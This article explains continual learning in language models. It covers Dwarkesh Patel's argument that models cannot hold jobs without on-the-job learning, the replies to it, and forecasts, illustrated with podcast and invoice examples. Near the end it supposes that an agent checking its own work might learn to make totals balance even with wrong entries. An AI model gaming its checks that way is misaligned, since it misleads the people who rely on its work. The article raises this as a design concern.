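# Continual learning and whether AI can automate jobs or AI research without it

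## How language models are trained and what they keep between jobs

Continual learning, in artificial intelligence, is lasting improvement from experience gained in use, without the loss of useful earlier abilities. People learn this way for most of their working lives, but large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products, mostly do not. A company trains a model, releases it, and leaves it largely unchanged until a newer one replaces it. Since 2025, researchers and forecasters have disputed how much this limits AI's ability to do ordinary jobs and the narrower job of improving AI.

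### Training, release and replacement

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with a very large number of connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. After training, a snapshot of the weights captures what the model has learned, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer.

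Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the network over a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and shifts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After billions or trillions of examples, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of professional knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, states that pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers don't repeat the process for each customer.

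The resulting model can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant, so developers train it further. They give it examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. For tasks with checkable results, they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program grades each attempt, so no person has to. The program might run tests on the model's code or compare its number with the known answer. The training algorithm then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a checker is often easy to build, but it is much less obvious how a program could check whether a podcast clip is funny.

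Once the company releases the model, the weights normally stay fixed. Using the model applies the weights to new text without changing them, so a user who praises an answer during a chat has no effect on them. Fixed weights offer some protection, according to Transformer, because hostile users could otherwise push a model towards racist output through their feedback. New training also tends to damage old abilities, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Some researchers are experimenting with models that keep changing in use. But the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) still described the normal practice as training followed by freezing in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a commentary on one such experiment from late November.

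Developers sometimes update a released model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on newer data. They also connect models to databases of recent facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both as ways to keep a large model up to date without repeating pretraining. Developers also release new models from time to time, so users who switch to them see improvement in jumps. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the company Thinking Machines, described this pattern in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a conversation published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). He said that people are amazed by a new model when it comes out, but that it begins to feel dumb after a month or so of use. This can happen even if the model hasn't got any worse, because users have had time to find its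 weaknesses and the model has no way to correct them.

### A week of podcast editing

Suppose a small podcast uses an AI assistant for a week to cut its recordings, tidy the transcripts and pick short clips to post online. Something similar already exists. In a paid sponsor message on the page for the conversation with Schulman, Patel's team describes using an agent that opens the transcript of a rough cut, matches the host's notes to the right moments, and suggests edits using a file of the host's preferences.

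A language model on its own only takes in text (or images and sound) and produces more of it. To edit a podcast it has to act, so engineers turn it into an agent, which is a model run in a loop with tools. The model produces a command, such as one to open Monday's transcript. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, then the model produces the next command, and so on until the task is done. Some people use "agent" to mean more than this. The programmer Simon Willison noticed in October 2025 that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was using it for something like an employee or intern you would hire. An agent in the plainer sense may or may not be able to hold down a job.

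The software around the model is called the harness. It runs the tools, stores files, and determines what text the model receives at the start of a job. It also compensates for particular weaknesses in the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of what it could read, so engineers built resets into the harness. It also warns that such fixes become outdated as models improve. The podcast assistant's behaviour therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and the podcast's staff can change the harness without changing the model.

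Within a session, the context window holds the text that a model can read at one time. On Monday, this includes the instructions and transcript from the harness, the host's comments and the model's own output. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works with windows of 200,000 or 1 million tokens. According to Transformer, 2 million tokens is about 25 novels. An hour of conversation is roughly ten thousand words, so Monday's episode fits easily.

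In-context learning is improvement within a session that comes from what is in the context window, while the model's weights stay unchanged. Suppose an assistant's first clips of an interview are poor. The host rejects three of them, explains that a clip should open on the guest's answer rather than the question, and recuts one by hand as an example. The next batch is better, and by the afternoon she accepts most of the assistant's clips. OpenAI demonstrated in-context learning with GPT-3 in 2020. Patel (2025) reported the same effect when drafting essays with a model, whose suggestions improved once it had a rewritten paragraph to work from.

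A model can lose some of this information even within a session. A long job fills the context window with transcripts, drafts and tool output. The software engineer Addy Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents* that a model's performance declines well before the window is full, and that a 24-hour run will not fit in any window now planned. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the session so far and continues from the summary, but this loses detail. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that instructions given only in conversation may be lost, while the project's main instruction file survives because the harness rereads it from disk.

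**When the session ends.** On Tuesday the assistant starts a new session with the same weights as on Monday morning and a fresh context window that doesn't contain Monday's corrections. Unless something restores them, the clips will again open on the question. Osmani, borrowing an image from Anthropic, compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each with no memory of the shift before. A recording of Monday's session may well be saved on disk, but it has no effect until a person or the harness puts part of it into the context window.

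Language models usually carry information between sessions through written notes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses two kinds of file for this. People write files of standing instructions, and the model keeps its own notes on the user's role and preferences, corrections and approved approaches, decisions about the work in progress, and where to find information kept elsewhere. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the standing instructions and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index to the model's notes. The model opens the more detailed notes only when a task seems to need them.

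Monday's file might record that clips should run under a minute and open on the guest's answer, and that the host dislikes music under speech. With those notes in its context window, the model avoids Monday's most obvious mistakes in Tuesday's first batch. Commercial products already handle taste this way. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) gives the example of Spiral, a writing tool that scores each draft against editorial principles and the user's voice, both stored in memory, and returns only the drafts that pass.

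The file is an incomplete record of Monday. It omits the three rejected clips and the host's recut version unless the model saved them, and it omits any pattern in her choices that nobody put into words. Whoever writes the notes must also choose what to keep before knowing what later work will need. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty in designing such systems. Even a saved note is only more text for the model to take into account. According to the Claude Code documentation, the model may not follow every instruction, and when two notes conflict it may follow either one.

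By Friday, then, the assistant's knowledge sits in three places.

| Where it sits | In the podcast example | What changes it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | General skill with language, code and editing | Training by the developer | Until the developer updates or replaces the model |
| Context window | Today's transcript, drafts and corrections | Every message and tool result | Until compaction or the end of the session |
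| Notes file | "Open on the guest's answer" | The model or a person writing to it | Until someone edits or deletes it |

Suppose the podcast had hired a person instead. On Monday she is slower than the assistant and knows less about almost every subject the guests discuss. The host corrects her in the same way. On Tuesday she remembers the rule about opening on the answer, as well as the clips that failed, the recut that worked, and when the host laughed. Nobody had to decide on Monday evening which of these to save. On Wednesday she makes a mistake, hears it on playback, and fixes it before anyone complains. By Friday she can guess what the host will say about a cut unlike any of the earlier ones. She may keep notes too, but she also remembers the week, whereas the assistant in Friday's session has only its notes.

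The assistant also has some advantages over her. The podcast can quickly copy a notes file for a second assistant, but it can't copy what she learned during her week. If the developer releases a better model over the weekend, the assistant may be much more capable in general on Monday, and the new model can still read the notes. But it will have no more experience of this show than the old model had on its first morning, unless that experience somehow got into the training data.

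### Two goals

The debate is about two goals, automating jobs and automating AI research, and whether the gap between the assistant and the employee matters depends on the goal.

Broad economic automation means AI doing most of the work people now do, across occupations. This includes the work of podcast editors, accountants, claims handlers and office managers. Much of what these people need to know is specific to one employer or client, and few of their results can be checked automatically.

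Automated AI research means AI improving AI with little or no human help. An AI researcher thinks of a change to a model's design or training data, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to decide what to try next. AI research is a single field whose practitioners work mostly in text and code, and many of them work for the companies that build the models. Many of its results are numbers. For example, a researcher can measure how well a model predicts text it did not see in training and use the result as a proxy for progress.

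Because of these differences, someone might expect AI research to be automated before ordinary jobs. The field is narrower, and it resembles the checkable tasks on which reinforcement learning already works well. Automated researchers might then find out how to build the abilities that ordinary jobs require, which would bring the automation of those jobs closer. Someone else might expect the opposite order, because much office work is more routine than research and needs fewer new ideas. One could also think that both goals must wait for AI that learns on the job, since researchers too build up judgement over years of practice.

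Forecasts can differ greatly depending on the event they predict. Patel summarised the views of the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). Erdil gave a probability of around 20% that an intelligence explosion (a burst of rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

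The question became prominent in June 2025, when Patel published an essay that called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and a reason to expect transformative AI later than many forecasters did. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed on Patel's podcast some months later, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the problem was easier than it looked. Patel's forecast has since changed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel (2026) predicted AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

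## The 2025 argument that AI cannot replace workers without learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2, 2025), Patel disputed the claim, which he often heard, that the language models of the day would transform the economy more than the internet had, even if nobody ever improved them. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.) Patel thought large companies had made little use of the models because it was hard to get them to do ordinary human work, not because managers were slow to adopt them.

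His reasons, together with those in a second essay from December, amount to this argument:

1. Workers are valuable mainly because they build up context and correct their own failures.
2. Language models don't improve in this way while people use them.
3. Prompts, session summaries and purpose-built training loops don't make up for it.
4. So models can do many of the subtasks in a job, but they can't hold most jobs.

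The second step roughly describes how companies release models, and few people dispute it when it is applied only to the weights. Most of the disagreement is about the first and third steps, and part of it is only about what "intelligence" means. Patel contrasted the ability to learn a job with "raw intelligence", and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that many people count fast learning as part of intelligence. (The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted this reply, along with a long one of his own, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*.) Patel could accept Greenblatt's usage without weakening his argument, since his premise is about what employers pay for.

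### A hundred hours of podcast tools

Patel drew his evidence from his own work. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to help produce his podcast. He had models rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, pick out clips to post, and draft essays with him passage by passage. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks.

These tasks make a good test case because they are short and self-contained, with text as both input and output, so trouble operating a computer or keeping to a plan for days can't explain a poor result. Patel granted that a model's first attempt at many tasks might beat an average person's, but said later attempts were no better because he had no way to give a model general feedback that would last. His human editors, meanwhile, had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the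 audience liked. Although Claude 4 Opus, then Anthropic's leading model, could produce a readable transcript, he still paid a person to do the job.

Patel repeated the complaint in his February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, but by then he rated models about seven out of ten at choosing clips. New models were better at the task when released, though months of use in his office had not improved them. If new releases keep getting better, many employers may stop minding that a model never improves on the job.

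This is one employer's experience, and the marks are his impressions. Mowshowitz thought a hundred hours was very little compared with the work somebody could put into such tools, and that Patel's trouble was partly a "Skill Issue". If a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to show a model how Patel writes, he could save some and load them at the start of every session. Mowshowitz also doubted the podcast was typical. Patel does work that most people can't do, and most hours of office work depend less on one person's taste. The example supports the second premise fairly well but is weak evidence about how many jobs resemble podcast editing.

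### Saxophone pupils and session summaries

Patel supported the third premise with an analogy. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into one, listening to the sound and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who instead sends the child away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails, so the teacher improves the notes for a third. Patel thought that no child would learn this way, however good the notes became, and that users had no other way to teach a language model.

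The analogy fits tacit skills, which a person can use but can't fully put into words, such as a saxophonist's control of breath and lips. A pupil can read that she should loosen her jaw, but she finds out how much by playing. An editor's sense of when a pause is funny may also be tacit, and a notes file wouldn't capture it.

The notes from the first child's lesson describe that child's bad habits and may be useless to the second, but a model starts every session with the same ability and tends to make the same mistakes. Mowshowitz compared this to rewinding time and sending in the same student, in the same mental state, as often as you want. A teacher who could do that could add one sentence to the notes, see whether the playing improved over several attempts, and keep or delete the sentence. After a few hundred trials, the notes would fit this pupil very closely.

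A language model also knows a great deal about editing before it sees any transcripts. It is more like a trained saxophonist joining an unfamiliar band than a beginner, and such a player might learn a lot from one page on how the band plays ballads. Mowshowitz added that the notes could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that the model could also write programs or give parts of the work to other copies with different instructions.

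This makes notes look more promising than they do in Patel's story. But Patel would still have to run the trials himself, while his editors got better without anyone running trials on them. The objection would answer him fully only if a model could judge its own results and revise its own notes.

Patel's other example came from programming, where written notes should do well because the work is already text. He found that after he compacted a Claude Code session into a summary, the agent often reversed an optimisation that had taken hard work to reach. The optimised code was still in the file, but the summary had left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to be even more brittle in work less text-based than software.

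Mowshowitz had run into the same problem. He suggested fixing it as human programmers do, with a comment in the code explaining why the odd-looking line is there. The agent would then read the explanation whenever it considered removing the line. He didn't yet know whether this worked but thought it should. If it does, the optimisation was lost because of bad record-keeping, which is easier to fix than an inability to learn.

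In the February interview, Patel also suggested that AI had advanced quickly in coding because a codebase serves as a memory outside the model, and that few other jobs have anything like it. Amodei thought the coding example supported his own view, because a new engineer may need six months to understand a codebase, while a model can gain the same understanding by reading the code into its context window. He told Patel that people at Anthropic had bigger complaints about the model than its lack of a year's experience at the company.

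The disagreement is about how much of an experienced worker's knowledge is already recorded in a form that a model can read. A codebase may hold most of it. A podcast's back catalogue and edit history probably hold some, but the conversations in the editing room are mostly lost.

Reading the material isn't always enough, however. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy described writing nanochat, a small and deliberately unusual program for building a chatbot. He had written his own routine to keep eight chips in step during training. The coding models of the time had access to the relevant code, but they kept trying to make him use the standard component instead. He blamed their memory of how people usually do it on the internet. A new employee might make the same mistake once and then learn not to repeat it.

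### Training loops and macrophages

A company can also fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning on the tasks it cares about, which avoids some of the problems with notes because it changes the model's weights. Patel objected that this is nothing like the deliberate way people improve, since nobody had to build a practice environment for each part of his editors' work. He could imagine a smarter model that took a general remark from him, invented its own checkable exercises and trained on them, but he thought this would be very hard to build and might not carry over to other kinds of task. Greenblatt disagreed, and thought that the present gap was one of degree and that reinforcement learning could come to resemble human learning.

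In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added an example about the effort such training takes. At a dinner, a biologist said she expected it would be a long time before AI could do her job. Her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it.

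Patel accepted that they could, but argued that it wouldn't be worth it. The biologist's laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, so the model would need training for that laboratory, and then again for the next small task. He thought a worker does a hundred things a day that need judgement and local knowledge, and that these change from day to day.

His argument holds when training a model for a task would cost more than it saves. Suppose that training costs *C*, that each use then saves *s*, and that the task comes up *n* times before it changes. The training pays for itself if *n* × *s* is greater than *C*. If a macrophage classifier cost $5,000 in engineering time and saved $2 a slide, the laboratory would need 2,500 slides to break even. For a task like using a spreadsheet, *n* is enormous because people in every company do it. It may be small for one laboratory's slides, and telling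 a colleague what that laboratory's macrophages look like takes only a few minutes.

In this example AI can do the task, so the example supports only a claim about cost. That claim would fail if *C* fell far enough, for example because agents built the training pipelines themselves. Greenblatt thought such an automated loop could probably already handle Patel's podcasting tasks, but that nobody had yet made it into an easy-to-use product.

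Mowshowitz argued that people are expensive to train as well. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then a residency, and in many jobs a new employee costs more than she brings in for years. This is a fair correction, but most of the expense is for general training, which is more like a model's pretraining than like a morning spent on one laboratory's slides. Once the biologist is trained, learning each further local skill takes little extra time or money, and Patel's comparison is about those local skills.

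### The December dilemma

When Patel wrote the December essay, AI companies were spending heavily on training models skill by skill. Smaller firms built practice environments for these companies, in which a model might learn to navigate a web browser or use Excel to write a financial model. Patel thought this spending was hard to reconcile with predictions of imminent AGI, since people don't have to practice using every program they might one day need. He argued that either models will soon learn on the job in a self-directed way, in which case there is no point in teaching them each skill beforehand, or they won't, in which case AGI is not imminent.

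Patel quoted the researcher Beren Millidge on companies paying doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and answers for AI models to imitate. Millidge compared this to the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists to turn their reasoning into computer code, and had moved slightly towards longer timelines as a result. Patel also argued that robot hardware is already good enough for a capable learner, because a person can learn with little practice to do useful work by controlling an existing robot remotely. Without such a learner, companies have to collect examples of someone picking up dishes in a thousand homes.

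Patel himself raised the objection that it is more efficient to train common skills once. Even if a model could learn Excel in its first week at work, it would be wasteful for every copy at every company to spend that week. He agreed that it makes sense to build in fluency with common tools such as browsers and terminals, but answered that people underestimate how much firm-specific knowledge most jobs require, and that models had no robust and efficient way to acquire it.

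This concession weakens the dilemma more than Patel allowed. If it makes sense to train a common skill once, even for a model that learns on the job, then a company's spending on Excel lessons isn't evidence of how far away such a model is. The answer about firm-specific knowledge still stands, because it doesn't depend on the dilemma. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the general reason for that answer in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. In his view, people become useful at work because they encounter their own particular part of the world, and the world is too big for anyone to put all of it into a system in advance.

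Amodei had a different reply when Patel put the puzzle to him. He said that Anthropic wanted its practice environments to be varied enough for the model to generalise, which means doing well on tasks outside its training, and wasn't trying to cover every skill. He compared this with early pretraining. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of text, mostly fiction as he remembered it, and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sweep of the internet and could continue a list of house sizes and prices in roughly the right proportion, although it had never seen that list. Amodei expected reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as the range of tasks grew.

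If he is right, the dilemma has a third option, because today's training would be how companies get to a model that learns on the job. An unsigned reader's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster in use, without further training. If they don't, Patel's worry still holds.

In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever gave reasons to expect disappointing results from AI models. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thought models were like the first student, only more so, and that companies made this worse by taking ideas for training environments from the tests they wanted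 models to do well on. This would help to explain why models did so well on tests while their economic effect lagged behind.

Patel also doubted that simply doing more reinforcement learning would be enough. He cited Toby Ord, who estimated from published charts for OpenAI's reasoning models that the compute used for this training would have to grow about a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Amodei reported that scores at Anthropic rose steadily with the logarithm of training time across a wide variety of tasks. Both claims could be true, since on a logarithmic trend each equal gain in score requires several times as much training as the last.

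Some people defended the spending on other grounds, saying it would produce an automated AI researcher that could then work out how to learn from experience. Patel found this very implausible at the time.

### What Patel forecast

The June essay contains three forecasts. In the first, Patel responds to Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had appeared on the podcast with his colleague Sholto Douglas. Bricken argued that even if AI progress stalled completely, white-collar tasks are so valuable, and data on them so easy to collect, that "we should expect to see them automated within the next five years". Patel replied that less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away in that case, though he expected AI to automate many tasks within the remaining jobs. Because his forecast assumes a stall, nobody can check it against a period in which models kept improving.

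The other two forecasts allow for progress. Each gives the year on which Patel would take an even bet.

- By 2028, AI can do the taxes for his small business from end to end, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. This includes finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices, and filing the form.
- By 2032, AI learns on the job as easily, organically, seamlessly and quickly as a person, for any white-collar work. His example was an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences, the channel and the audience as well as a human editor would.

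Patel's reasons for the tax date have little to do with continual learning. Bricken and Douglas had expected reliable agents of this kind by the end of 2026. Patel thought that training them would be slow, because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and because nobody had a large collection of recorded computer use to train on. He added that even ideas that look simple take time to get working, citing the two years between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Mowshowitz replied that tax work breaks down into small steps that are easy to check, and was inclined to bet against Patel on both dates. An AI that does taxes in 2028 would therefore show progress in computer use, but would not necessarily be able to learn from experience.

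Patel's reasoning for the 2032 date was looser. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to existing models, but he thought seven years was a long time, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. He said his probability distributions were very wide, and he thought superintelligence by 2028 was plausible. He also expected the chance of AGI in any given year to fall after 2030. Developers had been increasing the computing power behind their leading systems more than fourfold a year, and he didn't think there would be enough chips, electricity or money to continue this for much longer.

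His view moved a little over the following months. In October, after interviewing Sutton, he wrote in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that fairly simple additions to language models might basically replicate continual learning. For example, developers could let a model decide when to fine-tune itself and reward it for doing this well. He said he was agnostic about whether this would work. In the December essay, he expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He expected it to be real progress, but thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

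Patel also acknowledged in December that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, and he concluded that jobs involve more than he had realised. He expected this to happen again. By 2030, he thought, companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, and he would be naming another missing ability. So on his account, continual learning may be necessary but not sufficient for automating most jobs.

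### Who agreed

Sutskever, the most prominent supporter, called Patel's advocacy of continual learning "important and correct" in conversation with him. He also had his own argument for the first premise. He said that people lack a huge amount of knowledge, so they aren't AGIs in the usual sense of systems that can already do everything. They start with a foundation of skills and learn the rest. He therefore pictured superintelligence as a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who doesn't know very much yet and goes on to become a programmer or a doctor. He thought models lag behind people because they generalise less well. His example was a teenager, who can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each action because she can already sense how badly she is doing.

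Sutton agreed with Patel that learning has to continue during normal life, but he considered language models the wrong starting point because they learn what a person would say and have no goal by which to judge whether an action is good or bad. Patel disagreed, arguing in October that imitating people gives a model a useful base for learning from experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) reports that Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

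When Patel asked why agents couldn't yet work like employees, Karpathy gave the lack of continual learning as one of several reasons. He said that agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what they were told. He compared a working day to a context window that fills up, and sleep to a process that moves some of the day into the brain's weights. Language models had no equivalent of that process. If he was right about the other reasons, solving continual learning alone would not have enabled agents to work like employees.

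Amodei was the clearest opponent of this argument, although he didn't claim that models already learned as people do. By February 2026 he was arguing that AI could make most of the progress it needed without solving continual learning. He said training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning gives it something like on-the-job learning, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He estimated that a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. He thought training and in-context learning might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and was certain they were enough to earn trillions of dollars in revenue.

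Amodei applied this to Patel's video editor. He argued that a capable model would go through the earlier interviews, the record of past edits and the audience's reactions online, question Patel and his staff, and then do the job. This challenges the first premise as much as the third, since workers may need six months of experience only because they can't read everything in an afternoon. Patel replied that employers commonly describe new staff as not very useful at first and very valuable later, and that he doubted AI would change the world hugely without the same ability to improve.

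Bricken argued that if companies can cheaply collect examples of each white-collar task, they can train models on all of them, and it matters less that the models don't learn afterwards. Patel's macrophage story is in effect a reply to this. Mowshowitz accepted that continual learning was unsolved but thought that people would reorganise work around what models can do, so AI could transform the economy without fitting into existing jobs. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Transformer quoted in January 2026, expected continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

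None of the company heads is a neutral witness. Amodei sells the current kind of model, while Sutskever and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue an alternative. Their dates also differ widely:

| Who | When | What they expected | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Human-level on-the-job learning for any white-collar work | Even odds by 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Patel | 2025 | The same milestone | 50% by the end of 2028 |
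| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee or intern | About a decade |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years |
| Douglas | By January 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | During 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | An AI editor as good as a human one after six months | Even odds on one to three years, at least 95% within ten |

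Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said he thought about the subject much as Patel did, apart from the date. His was earlier because he expected AI that was superb at coding to speed up the research.

Some of the other differences arise because each person was predicting something different. A product that remembers its users' corrections well enough to please them could make Douglas's forecast come true but still fall far short of Patel's 2032 standard, which requires an AI to learn any white-collar job as quickly as a person can.

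## What counts as continual learning

An agent is a continual learner if using it changes it in a lasting way. This yes-or-no condition is easy to meet. The podcast assistant meets it by saving the rule about opening on the guest's answer, provided the harness loads the rule again on Tuesday. How well the assistant learns is a matter of degree, and depends on how often its experience leads to an update, how much it gains from each update, and how much of its earlier ability it keeps.

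Even people get worse at skills they don't use. But an agent can lose a lesson because a new session starts without it or because a later update overwrites it. Catastrophic forgetting is a severe case of overwriting.

The term "continual learning" predates today's language models. It traditionally means learning incrementally from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2024). Most research has studied a narrower problem, incremental classification. For example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs, then learns to recognise birds, and the researcher tests whether it can still recognise cats. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) criticises this focus and argues that current methods often fail on other problems, including some in robotics. A researcher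 who reports good progress on continual learning may therefore mean progress only on incremental classification.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* applies the term "continual" to problems instead of learners. A problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning. By that definition, podcast editing is continual because the guests and the audience keep changing. If a job has only a few rules that never change, an agent could learn them in a month and then stop, so the job is not continual.

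### One update, step by step

Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a formal version in *Continual Learning Exam*, which introduces a test of agents on sequences of professional tasks:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

- *n* numbers the updates, starting from 0. It doesn't count days or tasks, and one task may lead to several updates.
- θₙ (theta) stands for the model's weights before the update.
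- sₙ is whatever the learner keeps outside the weights. In an agent this means the notes, memories and skill files in the harness.
- eₙ is the experience available for the update, such as records of what the agent did, what its tools returned, and any corrections or rewards. It can include older records.
- Uₙ is the procedure that turns the experience into a change. It could be a training algorithm, an instruction to write down lessons, or both.

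Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent to enter suppliers' invoices for a client, a chain of bakeries. On Monday the agent enters a mill's delivery charge as part of the cost of the flour. The firm's bookkeeper rejects the entry and explains that this client records delivery separately, under code 6200.

With fixed weights, the update changes only the notes. θ₀ is the model as its developer released it, and s₀ is a notes file with nothing in it about the bakeries. e₀ consists of the invoice, the agent's entry and the bookkeeper's comment. U₀ is the harness's instruction to review each session's corrections and save anything worth keeping. The result is (θ₀, s₁), where s₁ is the notes file with the added line "Bakeries: delivery goes under 6200." On Tuesday the harness puts that line in the context window, and the model enters the next delivery charge correctly.

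On Wednesday an invoice arrives for Italian flour. The agent uses code 6200 again, and the bookkeeper explains that on imports this client counts delivery as part of the cost of the goods. The agent should add an exception for imports to its note. If it replaces the line with Wednesday's rule, it will get domestic deliveries wrong again. An agent can therefore overwrite old lessons even when its weights never change.

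Now suppose the firm changes the weights instead. It would probably wait for more experience, so let e₀ be 200 entries with the bookkeeper's corrections. The simplest U₀ is one step of gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks:

θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L(θ₀; e₀)

L is a measure of error, which is high when the model assigns the corrected entries a low probability. ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign means that the weights move in the opposite direction, so the error falls. Training usually takes many of these steps. The firm might include invoices from other clients in s₀ so that the model keeps its earlier skills. After training, the model uses code 6200 for the bakeries without a note in its context window. But it may also use that code for a law firm that records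 delivery under a different one, if the training examples didn't include any clients the rule doesn't apply to.

The equation requires only a change, so a harness that saved meaningless text would satisfy it. Zhao and colleagues therefore add that the change should aim to improve later performance while preserving useful earlier abilities. A good update raises the agent's accuracy on the bakeries' invoices and leaves its accuracy on everyone else's about the same. Sample efficiency is how much accuracy on the bakeries' invoices rises with each correction.

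This assumes somebody supplies the corrections, and a busy bookkeeper won't check every entry. In his reply to Patel's June essay, Greenblatt guessed that people learn on the job mostly by noticing whether something went well and then learning a lot from it. He thought AI was worse than people at both. He also said self-verification has to be robust, meaning it stays accurate even when the learner is trying to score well on it. If the agent counted an entry as correct whenever the totals balanced, it might learn to make them balance even with wrong entries.

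### Whether the weights have to change

Some of the disagreement about whether current AI learns continually is about what has to change for a system to count as learning. According to Transformer, modern language models are not capable of continual learning because nothing in them functions like the hippocampus. This part of the brain can take in new information without overwriting everything else, while the neocortex changes gradually, more as an artificial network does in training. *Continuous learning requires durability, not weight updates* takes the opposite view. It uses a definition from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI research, who defined learning as any more or less permanent change in a system's capacity for adapting to its environment. The invoice agent's notes produce such a change, so on this view the agent learns.

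Simon's test suits the debate about jobs better, because an employer cares whether the work improves, not where the improvement is stored. But where it is stored matters for safety testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that government testers examine a fixed model and their results hold until its next update. If the bookkeeping agent's notes change every day, θ is still the model the testers examined, but the agent now works with both θ and *s*.

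The equation also leaves open who runs the update. If the bookkeeper types the rule into the notes file herself, the agent's later work still improves, but this kind of learning uses up her time. Zhao and colleagues rank agents in five tiers, mostly by how much they decide for themselves:

| Tier | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Learn by fixed rules that determine what it learns from, when and how |
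| 2 | Make those decisions itself within a familiar family of tasks |
| 3 | Adapt its way of learning to unfamiliar fields without a new procedure designed by people |
| 4 | Design and carry out investigations of a research problem that someone gives it |
| 5 | Choose its own research problems |

In this scheme, current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex belong to the first tier and show signs of the second. Each tier includes the abilities of those below it, so an agent that does research must already be able to learn unfamiliar kinds of work. This is a substantial assumption, and people who expect AI research to be automated before office work would reject it.

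### Neighbouring terms

Several other terms describe part of what the invoice agent does. Each can contribute to continual learning, but none guarantees it.

| Term | In the invoice example | When it contributes to continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | After two corrections in the morning, the agent gets the afternoon's delivery charges right | Something carries the corrections into later work |
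| Retrieval from a memory store | The harness searches saved text for "delivery" and shows the model what it finds | The agent's experience adds to the store or revises it |
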